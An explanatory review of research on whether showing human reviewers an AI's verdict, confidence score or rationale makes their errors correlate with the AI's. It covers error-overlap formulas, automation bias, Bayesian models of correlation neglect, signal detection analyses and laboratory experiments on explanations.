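# Withholding AI confidence scores and rationales to keep reviewer errors independent

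## What a reviewer can be shown, and how two checks come to fail together

In many fields, an AI system now makes a first judgment on a case and a person reviews it. The case may be a tissue slide, a log of another AI system's actions, or a claim that may be false. Reviewers usually see the AI's answer alongside the case, often with a confidence score and a short rationale. Designers can withhold any of this AI output, and researchers in human–computer interaction, medicine and AI safety have asked whether they should. They worry that a reviewer who has read the AI's output will make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, which are the cases the review is meant to catch. This is a particular concern for AI developers because they use human judgments to train and monitor models, so a mistake the reviewer misses can carry over into the next model.

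### The layers of an AI's output

Fact-checking shows the layers clearly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system, built at Google DeepMind, that checks one sentence from a chatbot's answer at a time. Suppose the sentence is "When it opened in 1932, the Sydney Harbour Bridge was the longest arch bridge in the world." It is false because the Bayonne Bridge near New York had opened a few months earlier with a slightly longer span, but a hurried reader could easily miss the error. The system splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for sources, picks out quotations, explains how they bear on each claim, and rates each claim and the sentence as a whole. It runs 50 times, and the most frequent rating becomes its answer.

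That answer, "accurate" or "inaccurate", is the recommendation. The confidence score is a number or grade for how likely the recommendation is to be correct. Jain and colleagues computed it as the share of usable runs that ended in the majority rating, and showed it to raters in a form such as "low (65%)". Scores are calibrated if they match the share of cases in which the AI is right, so that of 100 sentences with a score of 65%, about 65 are labelled correctly. Jain and colleagues' scores were fairly close to calibrated. The rationale is the AI's stated reasons. In this system it is a written explanation for each claim, while in image tasks it is more often a heatmap over part of the picture. The evidence is the search results and quotations the AI found, without its reasoning or recommendation.

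The layers leave different amounts of work to the reviewer. A reviewer who sees "accurate (90%)" can do little but agree or start from scratch. A reviewer who sees one quotation giving Sydney's span and another giving Bayonne's has to compare the two numbers and draw the conclusion alone. But the AI chose the quotations, and a selection that omits Bayonne biases the reviewer towards "accurate" almost as strongly as the label would. Jain and colleagues warned their raters that quoted text came verbatim from the web page but could still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Partial disclosure, which means showing only some layers, or showing layers only at certain times or on certain cases, can therefore weaken the AI's influence on a reviewer but will seldom eliminate it.

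### Why accuracy alone does not make a good second check

Suppose a hospital can choose between two AI systems, each right on 90% of cases. One fails on the cases its doctors also get wrong, while the other fails on different cases and catches what the doctors miss. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, use this comparison to argue that a hospital should measure the overlap of errors as well as accuracy, because the two systems are equally accurate but only one is much use as a check. Programs written separately from one specification can also fail together, though software engineers had hoped they would fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson put 27 such programs through a million tests each and found that they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

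A short formula gives the size of the problem. Let a be the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's, and r the correlation between their errors across cases, which is 0 if an AI error makes a reviewer error neither more nor less likely. Then

P(both wrong) = ah + r·√(a(1−a)h(1−h))

The product ah is how often both checks would fail if their errors were independent. The remaining term is the covariance of the two errors. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the AI's errors have standard deviation √(a(1−a)) and the reviewer's √(h(1−h)), and the covariance is r times the product of the two. Shi, Christ and colleagues call this covariance the excess joint error in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Ghanem uses the same kind of split in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) to calculate how often a software flaw gets past both the system that writes the code and the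 system that tests it.

Put a at 0.10 and h at 0.20. With r = 0, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of cases. The square root comes to 0.12, so r = 0.5 adds 6 points and brings the total to 8%. The AI is wrong on 10% of cases either way, which means that the reviewer's error rate on AI-wrong cases climbs from 20% to 80%. In 1,000 cases:

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
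| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

The reviewer makes 200 errors in each column, so tracking only the reviewer's accuracy would show no difference. But at r = 0.5, more of these errors fall on cases the AI also gets wrong. On a true-or-false question, two wrong answers always match, so a check for disagreement would miss these cases. Among the cases where the AI and reviewer agree, the share that are wrong rises from 2.7% at r = 0 to 9.3% at r = 0.5.

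A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Shi and colleagues collected judgments from paid raters and language models on tasks that included checking facts, spotting deception and recognising unsafe plans. The errors of raters who worked without AI help correlated with a model's at 0.41, and the errors of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, correlated with each other at 0.60. When errors are rare, a much weaker correlation can double the rate at which both checks fail. Amoei and colleagues work through a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which a clinician errs on 9.5%, a model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. That overlap is about twice the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent, although the correlation is only about 0.10.

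### Shared error and induced error

Shared error occurs when the reviewer and the AI fail on the same case without either influencing the other, because the case is hard or because both lack the same information. If the top search results all repeat that Sydney's bridge was the longest, a reviewer with a browser and an AI with a search tool will probably both get it wrong. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that some inputs are harder than others for everyone, and that this alone is enough to make the covariance positive. Amoei and colleagues note that in breast screening, the lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

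An induced error occurs when the reviewer fails on an AI-wrong case because the AI's output was on the screen. Without that output, this reviewer would have looked up other arch bridges, but after reading "accurate" and a tidy explanation, the reviewer moves on. Ghanem ties this to the formula by pointing out that a person's error rates are no longer independent of the machine's if the person reads its verdict before forming a view. A clinician's answer can also influence a model's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a clinical trial, in which a language model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

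Hiding the AI's output can remove only the errors that the output induces. A reviewer who never sees the verdict still encounters the same misleading web pages. To measure how much of the overlap in errors is removable, researchers need people who judge the same cases without the AI, as some raters did in the work by Shi and colleagues. Panels of three unassisted raters were wrong on 63.3% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Panels that saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers, each with a short rationale, were wrong on 79.4%. These figures suggest that hiding the output would reduce the overlap by about 16 percentage points and leave most of it in place. The estimate is rough because the conditions were separate studies without documented random assignment, and the answers that raters saw came from different runs of the model than those used for scoring.

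### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the need for two scores

Over-reliance means doing worse with the AI's output than without it on cases the AI gets wrong. Jain and colleagues define it this way, using unassisted raters as the baseline so that errors raters would share with the AI anyway are not counted. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten use a looser rule. These count any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the reviewer was already wrong before seeing the AI. Another ten take a view of reliance that excludes such cases, because the advice did not turn a right judgment into a wrong one. Over-reliance rates from the two sets are therefore not comparable, and the looser rule will make hiding output look more promising than it is.

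Under-reliance is failing to use the AI's output when the AI is right. For example, the AI correctly labels the bridge sentence inaccurate, but the reviewer is unpersuaded or inattentive and passes it anyway. Under-reliance lowers accuracy as surely as over-reliance does, and any design that withholds the AI's output risks more of it.

A single accuracy figure combines the two failures but weights them unequally, because the AI is usually right far more often than it is wrong. If the reviewer from the worked example, who is right on 80% of cases, simply copied an AI that is right on 90%, the reviewer's accuracy would rise by ten points, but they would catch none of the AI's errors. The panels that saw Sonnet's candidate answers showed a milder form of this effect. Their overall accuracy was close to that of the unassisted panels (61.7% against 62.5%), because a gain of 7.3 points on the questions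 Sonnet got right nearly cancelled the loss on the questions it got wrong.

Scoring cases with right advice separately from cases with wrong advice can also change how we interpret an apparent improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no detectable difference. The explanations made people follow the advice more, with no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

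### Automation bias and anchoring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from human factors research. A reviewer who passes the bridge sentence because it is labelled "accurate" makes an error of commission. If the AI's list of claims includes the year of opening but leaves out "longest in the world", a reviewer who checks only the listed claims makes an error of omission.

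*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows wrong AI advice. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. In 7% of cases, the expert was right alone but wrong with the AI, and the AI's advice was also wrong. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings, since no group read the images twice without the AI.

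Anchoring is insufficient adjustment away from a starting value. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, which *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) recounts, participants saw a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They judged whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was larger or smaller than that number, then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, though the number was irrelevant to the answer. Researchers often measure anchoring on AI advice as the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate; 0 means that the person ignored the advice and 1 that the person adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate counted for almost as much as the expert's own. Giving advice about half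 the weight is generally sensible when it is sound and independent, but it does harm when people give wrong advice the same weight as right advice.

### Two hopes for a rationale

Most people agree that a bare verdict can sway a reviewer, but they disagree about what happens when the AI also gives its reasons. Suppose its rationale is that the Sydney bridge had a longer span than New York's Hell Gate Bridge, the previous record holder. With one search, a reviewer can find that Hell Gate had already lost the record to Bayonne, which overturns the verdict. The hope is that a rationale gives the reviewer a specific place to look for the flaw, which a label never does. But the same rationale is fluent and its comparison of the two spans is true, so the reviewer may feel that the checking is already done.

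The literature supports both outcomes and suggests two factors that might determine which occurs. The first is how much effort checking takes. According to earlier work summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. The second is how much the reviewer already trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites findings that people tend to believe plausible long explanations without examining their accuracy or logic. It tests whether explanations help more when shown only at moments of low trust, when the reader is readier to examine them.

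Showing evidence without reasoning may have a different effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26), whereas those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. These correlations don't show what causes what. Explanations may increase reliance, or people who already trust the AI may turn to its explanations while those who doubt it check the evidence.

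Confidence scores can direct a reviewer's effort to the low-scoring sentences that need it, but they can also lead the reviewer to check high-scoring sentences less carefully. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in twenty of the sentences it scores at 95%.

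## Theory of when showing the AI's output harms a decision

On average, seeing an AI's recommendation does not worsen the decisions of a reviewer who reasons perfectly, and may improve them. Decision theorists call such a reviewer Bayesian, meaning that they hold a probability for each possible answer and revise it by exactly as much as each new piece of evidence warrants. A Bayesian reviewer who knows how often the AI is right, and how its evidence relates to their own, gives a useful recommendation its proper weight and ignores a worthless one. The case for hiding the AI's output therefore depends on how real reviewers differ from this ideal. Most of the theory concerns how they weigh the output, and some concerns how hard they work after seeing an answer.

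### What the AI adds to what the reviewer knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of showing an AI's output into a benefit and a penalty. They start from the value of information, v, which is the most that a signal could reduce a person's expected loss if the person used it optimally. (The loss is a score for how far a decision falls from the truth.) If H is what the reviewer knows about a case and A is the AI's output, the marginal value of the output is

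v(A|H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

This is the value of having both, less the value of what the reviewer had already.

An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to its marginal value. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and they draw on different evidence. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, too little to justify treatment, but two raise it to 83.1%, so the two sources are valuable together even though either is nearly useless alone. Conversely, an accurate AI that summarises an X-ray could help a novice a great deal but give almost no new information to an expert who has already read the image.

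Their central result is an identity:

gain from showing the output = v(A|H) − behavioural penalty

The behavioural penalty is the expected distance between the decision an ideal reasoner would make with both signals and the decision the reviewer makes. Showing the output does harm when this penalty exceeds the output's marginal value. The identity holds for losses such as squared error, which score an estimate or a probability, but not exactly for a plain count of right and wrong answers.

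### Counting the same evidence twice

The harm could come from any mistake people make in using the AI's output. Amin and colleagues study one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's signal as independent of their own although both rest partly on the same evidence.

In the earlier Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the reviewer starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and finds a travel page that calls the bridge the longest of its kind. If such pages are four times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds move to 4 to 1 in favour of "accurate". But the reviewer also half remembers a longer arch near New York, and would be six times as likely to have that memory if the sentence were false. The odds are now 4 to 6, a 40% chance that the sentence is accurate, and the reviewer correctly marks it inaccurate.

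Now suppose the screen also showed the AI's output, "accurate (80%)", based on the same travel page. That 80% is the page's 4 to 1 odds written as a probability, so a Bayesian would stay at 40%. A reviewer who treats the AI as a second source multiplies the odds by four again, gets 16 to 6, or 73%, and passes the sentence. This reviewer has mistaken the page's evidence for new evidence, which can happen even if the AI's score is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer trusts it exactly as much as it deserves.

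How often this matters depends on the overlap, λ, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's pieces of evidence that the reviewer already has. In the bridge example λ is 1. For the general case they have the reviewer estimate a quantity, with squared error as the loss. Each source has a precision, the inverse of its variance, so that a higher number means a more reliable source. Write τ₀ for the precision of what anyone would assume before looking at the case, τH for the reviewer's and τA for the AI's. A reviewer who neglects the correlation then has an expected loss of

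1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The first term is the loss if all of the AI's evidence were new, and the second is the loss added by the overlap. Without the AI, the loss is 1/(τ₀ + τH). With all three precisions set to 1, the reviewer's loss is 0.50 alone, 0.33 with an AI that has no overlap, and 0.56 with an AI that has complete overlap. With complete overlap, a Bayesian would have stayed at 0.50.

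The dividing line is an overlap of one half. Below it, most of the AI's evidence is new to the reviewer, and showing the output helps however weak the AI is. Above it, a weak AI does harm, and its output becomes worth showing only when τA exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1). There is also an upper limit. Once the AI is strong enough, its answer alone beats the reviewer's faulty combination of the two. (With a Bayesian reviewer this would never happen.) The table gives the ranges of AI precision for one low, one intermediate and one high overlap, with τ₀ and τH both at 1:

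| Overlap | Reviewer alone is best | Reviewer with the AI's output is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Withholding the AI's output is the right policy wherever the reviewer does best alone. At intermediate overlap, this is true only when the AI is weak. At high overlap (above 0.75 with these settings), the reviewer should work alone until the AI outperforms them, and complementary performance, where the two together do better than either alone, is impossible.

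When a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, letting the AI decide alone removes the check, so we should compare the reviewer's decisions with and without the AI's output. At an overlap of 0.85, seeing the output never helps. The AI would need a precision of 1.4 for its output to help, but its precision cannot exceed about 1.18, because the evidence it shares with the reviewer cannot exceed the evidence the reviewer has.

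A better AI will not necessarily overlap less with what reviewers already know. If a new model draws more evidence from the same pool, such as the public web, it picks up new and redundant pieces in roughly constant proportion, so Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a property of the domain. The overlap changes when the AI gains a new kind of source or when reviewers start looking at different things. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate what is new to the reviewer from what is not.

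### Trust, and two tests of the model

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a number β for how much of the proper weight the reviewer gives the AI's signal. If the reviewer ignores overlap entirely, showing the signal can do harm once the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2. That threshold is 0.5 at full weight, as before, 0.75 at half the proper weight, and 0.25 at one and a half times the proper weight. Distrust therefore partly protects people who double-count, although it makes them less accurate when the AI is strong. So a rationale written to build trust could turn a harmless display into a harmful one without changing the evidence behind it.

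Kong and colleagues fitted the model to existing data in which 315 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The workers gave the AI only about 28% of the weight a Bayesian would have given it. The data ruled out complete neglect of the correlation but left the workers' degree of awareness uncertain. Estimated overlap was very low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The model predicts that showing the output helps when overlap is this low, which matches the rise in accuracy. Kong and colleagues did not test the more interesting prediction, that a weak AI does harm when overlap is high.

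Radiology is a more likely place to find that harm, because the AI and the doctor look at the same image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that people whose only error is to give the AI too little weight still benefit from its help, but people who ignore the dependence between the AI's information and their own can make worse decisions with it. In the paper's experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and the model of their behavior that best fit the readings included both errors. The predictions did not improve diagnostic quality on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Quality rose when the AI was highly confident and fell when it was uncertain. One would expect this pattern if an uncertain prediction adds little to the image and radiologists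 still treat it as a separate opinion.

### An argument for showing everything

All of this assumes that the reviewer's own evidence is fixed, but a reviewer who sees a confident answer may also stop looking for evidence sooner. Some theorists have concluded that a designer should make the AI's output less precise, for example by replacing an exact score with a vaguer one, to keep people working.

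Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, test this without modelling the reviewer's reasoning. They define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability x that it is true. Suppose a designer takes equal numbers of statements scored 0.5 and 0.9 and shows "0.7" for all of them. Accuracy changes from the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) to V(0.7). If V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, the average is higher than V(0.7), so blurring the scores reduces accuracy. In their online fact-checking experiment, V was convex. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the resulting loss of accuracy was too small to outweigh the benefit of seeing the exact score.

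A second experiment confirmed the main predictions. When people had to decide every case, showing them the AI's probability worked better than hiding it, and a coarse three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability. When the AI could decide the cases it was confident about, showing people its output on the remaining cases added almost no benefit.

This is good evidence for disclosure, but it has two limits. The method assumes that V is the same under every disclosure policy, and Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails when the person's evidence and the AI's are dependent, which is when they expect disclosure to do harm. V is also a single accuracy figure, so gains on cases the AI gets right can hide losses on those it gets wrong.

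### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes the two kinds of case by describing a person's use of advice with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion is how ready they generally are to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these ideas to the cases where the reviewer's own answer and the AI's recommendation differ. The hit rate, HR, is the share of correct opposing recommendations that the reviewer adopts. The false alarm rate, FAR, is the share of incorrect ones. Then

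sensitivity: d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

criterion: c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more willingness to go along. If the reviewer alone is right with probability pH and the AI with probability pAI, the reviewer's accuracy with advice is

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

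The first term covers cases where the reviewer's initial answer and the AI's answer were both right. In the second, the reviewer was right, the AI was wrong, and the reviewer kept their answer. In the third, the reviewer was wrong and accepted the AI's correction.

For example, a reviewer might be right on 75% of cases alone and the AI on 80%, with independent errors. The reviewer adopts the AI's answer in 50% of cases where only the AI is right (HR = 0.50) and in 30% of cases where only the reviewer was right (FAR = 0.30). Accuracy is then 0.60 + 0.105 + 0.10 = 80.5%. If a rationale makes the advice more persuasive without helping the reviewer tell right advice from wrong advice, and both rates rise by 15 points, accuracy increases to 0.60 + 0.0825 + 0.13 = 81.25%.

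| | No AI output | Recommendation | With persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR | – | 50% | 65% |
| FAR | – | 30% | 45% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | – | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Criterion, c | – | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| Accuracy, all cases | 75% | 80.5% | 81.25% |
| Accuracy, AI-right cases | 75% | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| Accuracy, AI-wrong cases | 75% | 52.5% | 41.25% |

The rationale leaves the reviewer no better at telling right advice from wrong and only shifts their criterion toward accepting it. An evaluation that reported average accuracy would still count the rationale as a small success, even though the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches drops from 52.5% to 41.25%. The correlation (r) between the reviewer's errors and the AI's rises from 0 without the output to 0.35 with the recommendation and 0.51 with the rationale.

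### How an average hides the loss of a check

In 1,000 cases, the AI is right 800 times and wrong 200 times. Showing the rationale adds 30 correct decisions when the AI is right and loses 22.5 when it is wrong, for a net gain of 7.5. Each one-point increase in HR raises accuracy by (1 − pH)pAI, here 0.20 points, and each one-point increase in FAR lowers it by pH(1 − pAI), here 0.15 points. Average accuracy therefore rises as long as FAR grows by less than 1.33 points for every point HR grows.

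That margin widens as the AI improves. With the same reviewer and an AI that is right on 95% of cases, FAR could grow by more than six points for each point of HR before the average fell. So the better the AI, the less we can tell from accuracy alone whether anyone is still catching its errors.

Whether to show the rationale depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, showing it is a slight improvement if missing an AI error and wrongly rejecting an AI answer are equally harmful. It does net harm if a missed error is more than 1.33 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. In a review meant to catch the AI's failures, the ratio is probably far higher than that.

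In an experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with the help of AI output that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed detectably between the groups. But seeing a recommendation changed the errors people made, because they needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. Relative to people without AI, their criterion was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when an explanation and uncertainty cues came with it. A group that could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation did not differ detectably from the people working alone.

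The criterion in this experiment measures readiness to say "present", not readiness to agree with the AI, so the result does not establish that the extra errors occurred in cases where the AI was wrong. The people without AI were also very reluctant to say "present", and in some jobs it would be welcome to make them more willing to say it. Face-matching experiments, in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person, have looked for similar shifts.

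Showing the AI's output can also raise the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the best theoretical reason to show a confidence score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) models an AI's metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In that model, a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher. If such a score raised HR to 0.65 and cut FAR to 0.15 in the worked example, average accuracy would be 85.75%, and accuracy on AI-wrong cases would rise to 63.75%.

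### What the models assume and what experiments can test

Even in that favourable case, accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong stays below the 75% that the reviewer achieves alone. Berger and colleagues assume that people never change their minds when they already agree with the AI, so accuracy on these cases is pH(1 − FAR), which cannot exceed pH. The assumption is reasonable when the reviewer sees only the AI's label, but it excludes the main hope for showing a rationale, which is that a reviewer about to make the same mistake will spot the flaw in the AI's reasons.

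In the example, the reviewer and the AI both start out wrong on the same 50 cases in 1,000. If the rationale exposed the error in 45% of those, the reviewer would correct 22.5 cases, and that benefit would exactly offset the number lost to persuasion. This is a high rate, but the theory doesn't rule it out.

The equation also assumes that the reviewer's errors and the AI's are independent before any advice is given. Where shared errors are common, reviewers start out less accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong, so its advice can change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. If unaided accuracy on those cases were 50% instead of 75%, the same rationale would lower accuracy after advice from 35% to 27.5%, a loss of 7.5 points instead of 11.25. The rates in the example are illustrative too. Berger and colleagues assembled ten datasets to compare advice with a procedure that keeps the two judgments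 separate. Across those datasets, people adopted correct opposing advice about 34% of the time and incorrect advice about 20% of the time.

The overlap models assume that a reviewer knows how precise each source is and errs only in combining them. Kong and colleagues also treat a recommended answer, a probability and a written explanation as equivalent ways of conveying the same signal, so their model can help decide when to show the AI's output but not which of these to show. Their data suggest that this choice matters. When they replaced the workers' choices with a rule that used only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question, the rule beat the workers paired with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lost to those paired with Llama, the weaker model, by 1.4. They attribute the loss to the workers seeing Llama's specific answer and reasoning, which the rule didn't use.

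Experiments can test several of the predictions. If double counting causes the harm, the harm should be greater when reviewers read the same sources as the AI than when they read different ones, and a display that marks which evidence the reviewer has already seen should reduce it. If rationales mainly persuade reviewers, HR and FAR should rise together, but if they inform reviewers, HR should rise and FAR should fall. If the harm comes from reviewers making less effort, they should spend less time on cases with confident scores and do worse on those the AI gets wrong.

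Telling these apart requires separate scores for AI-right and AI-wrong cases, an unaided comparison group, and an analysis that can detect improvement. For the datasets in which different people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues inferred the adoption rate from the difference between the groups, and set it to zero wherever people had moved away from the AI's answer. Moving away from the AI is an improvement when the AI is wrong, so this method would not detect the benefit of a rationale that helped reviewers notice a mistake.

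## Laboratory experiments on explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the best-known test of whether rationales inform people or merely persuade them, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. They compared these workers with people working alone, and scored the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. Adding rationales to the advice did not make people more accurate overall. On two of the three tasks, rationales made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they only made the advice more convincing. Most later experiments have had similar results, but a few have found rationales that help people catch the AI's errors, usually because they make the answer quick to check.

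### Why earlier studies favoured explanations

Before 2021, several studies had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was nearly always much more accurate than the people. Four of their examples show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and its explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
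| Spotting fake hotel reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People given explanations were more accurate than people working alone every time, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. When an AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation they have not read.

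The accuracy formula from signal detection theory indicates how generous this test is. If errors are independent, people in the first row become more accurate as long as their acceptance of wrong corrections rises by less than 6.4 points for every point their acceptance of right ones rises. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the break-even rate is one for one, so a merely persuasive explanation, which raises both kinds of acceptance equally, does not improve accuracy.

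### Three tasks with an evenly matched AI

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. In two of the tasks, each person labelled 50 beer or book reviews as mostly positive or mostly negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and unassisted people in pilot studies were right on 87% for beer and 85% for books. The third task used 20 four-option logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI scored 65% and people in the pilot scored 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. On the review tasks they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

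Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence score, and one group saw only these. A second group also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, and for LSAT questions it was a short written argument. A third group saw explanations of both the recommended answer and the second-ranked one. A fourth group saw adaptive explanations, which covered only the recommended answer when the AI's confidence was high and both answers when it was not.

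Poor explanations might have caused a poor result, so one more group on the review tasks saw adaptive highlights that a researcher had chosen by hand. People wrote all of the LSAT explanations. The researchers condensed arguments for the correct answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation supporting the recommended answer reached 88%, a difference well within chance. On all three tasks, showing the recommendation and score produced complementary performance, and no form of explanation improved on it significantly. The hand-picked highlights did no better than the automatic ones.

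The flat average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Highlights could have this effect by leading people to stop reading early. For example, a review that opens with praise and closes with disappointment looks positive to anyone who stops at the highlighted first sentence. When participants described how they had worked, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

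Book reviews were an exception, which shows that highlights do not always make people worse at catching errors. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its recommended answer improved people's accuracy by 5% over showing only the score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on books for themselves and learned to trust it less. But they also report that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on books than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

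With the adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence cases, but final accuracy did not rise significantly. The explanations argued both sides on the 25 reviews in each set where the AI was least confident, and these included seven of its eight mistakes. But the AI was right on the other 18, so extra scepticism helps only if people can tell which seven are wrong.

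### The same result with newer rationales

Rationales written by language models are much more fluent than the highlights of 2021, but they have not changed the result much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a threshold. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw a brief explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

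Accuracy did not differ detectably between these groups. People who read the neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who read none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extreme style did not raise reliance any further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, so a plain, reasonable tone may be riskier than an openly persuasive one.

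*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants saw the AI's output in stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose across the stages, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

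The main evidence on the other side comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They started from Bansal's result, which they read as showing that when the AI was wrong, people using it did worse than people without it. They doubted that this was inevitable, because people constantly overrule machines in everyday life, for instance when a phone suggests an unsuitable reply to an email from their boss.

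In five experiments, 731 crowd workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people working alone got right in pilots. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

In the first experiment, the drawn route made no difference on small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, or on medium ones. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong recommendations and were more accurate overall than people who saw only the recommended exit. The second experiment replaced the drawing with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but following them took about as much work as solving the maze.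 People who read them accepted as many wrong recommendations as people with no explanation.

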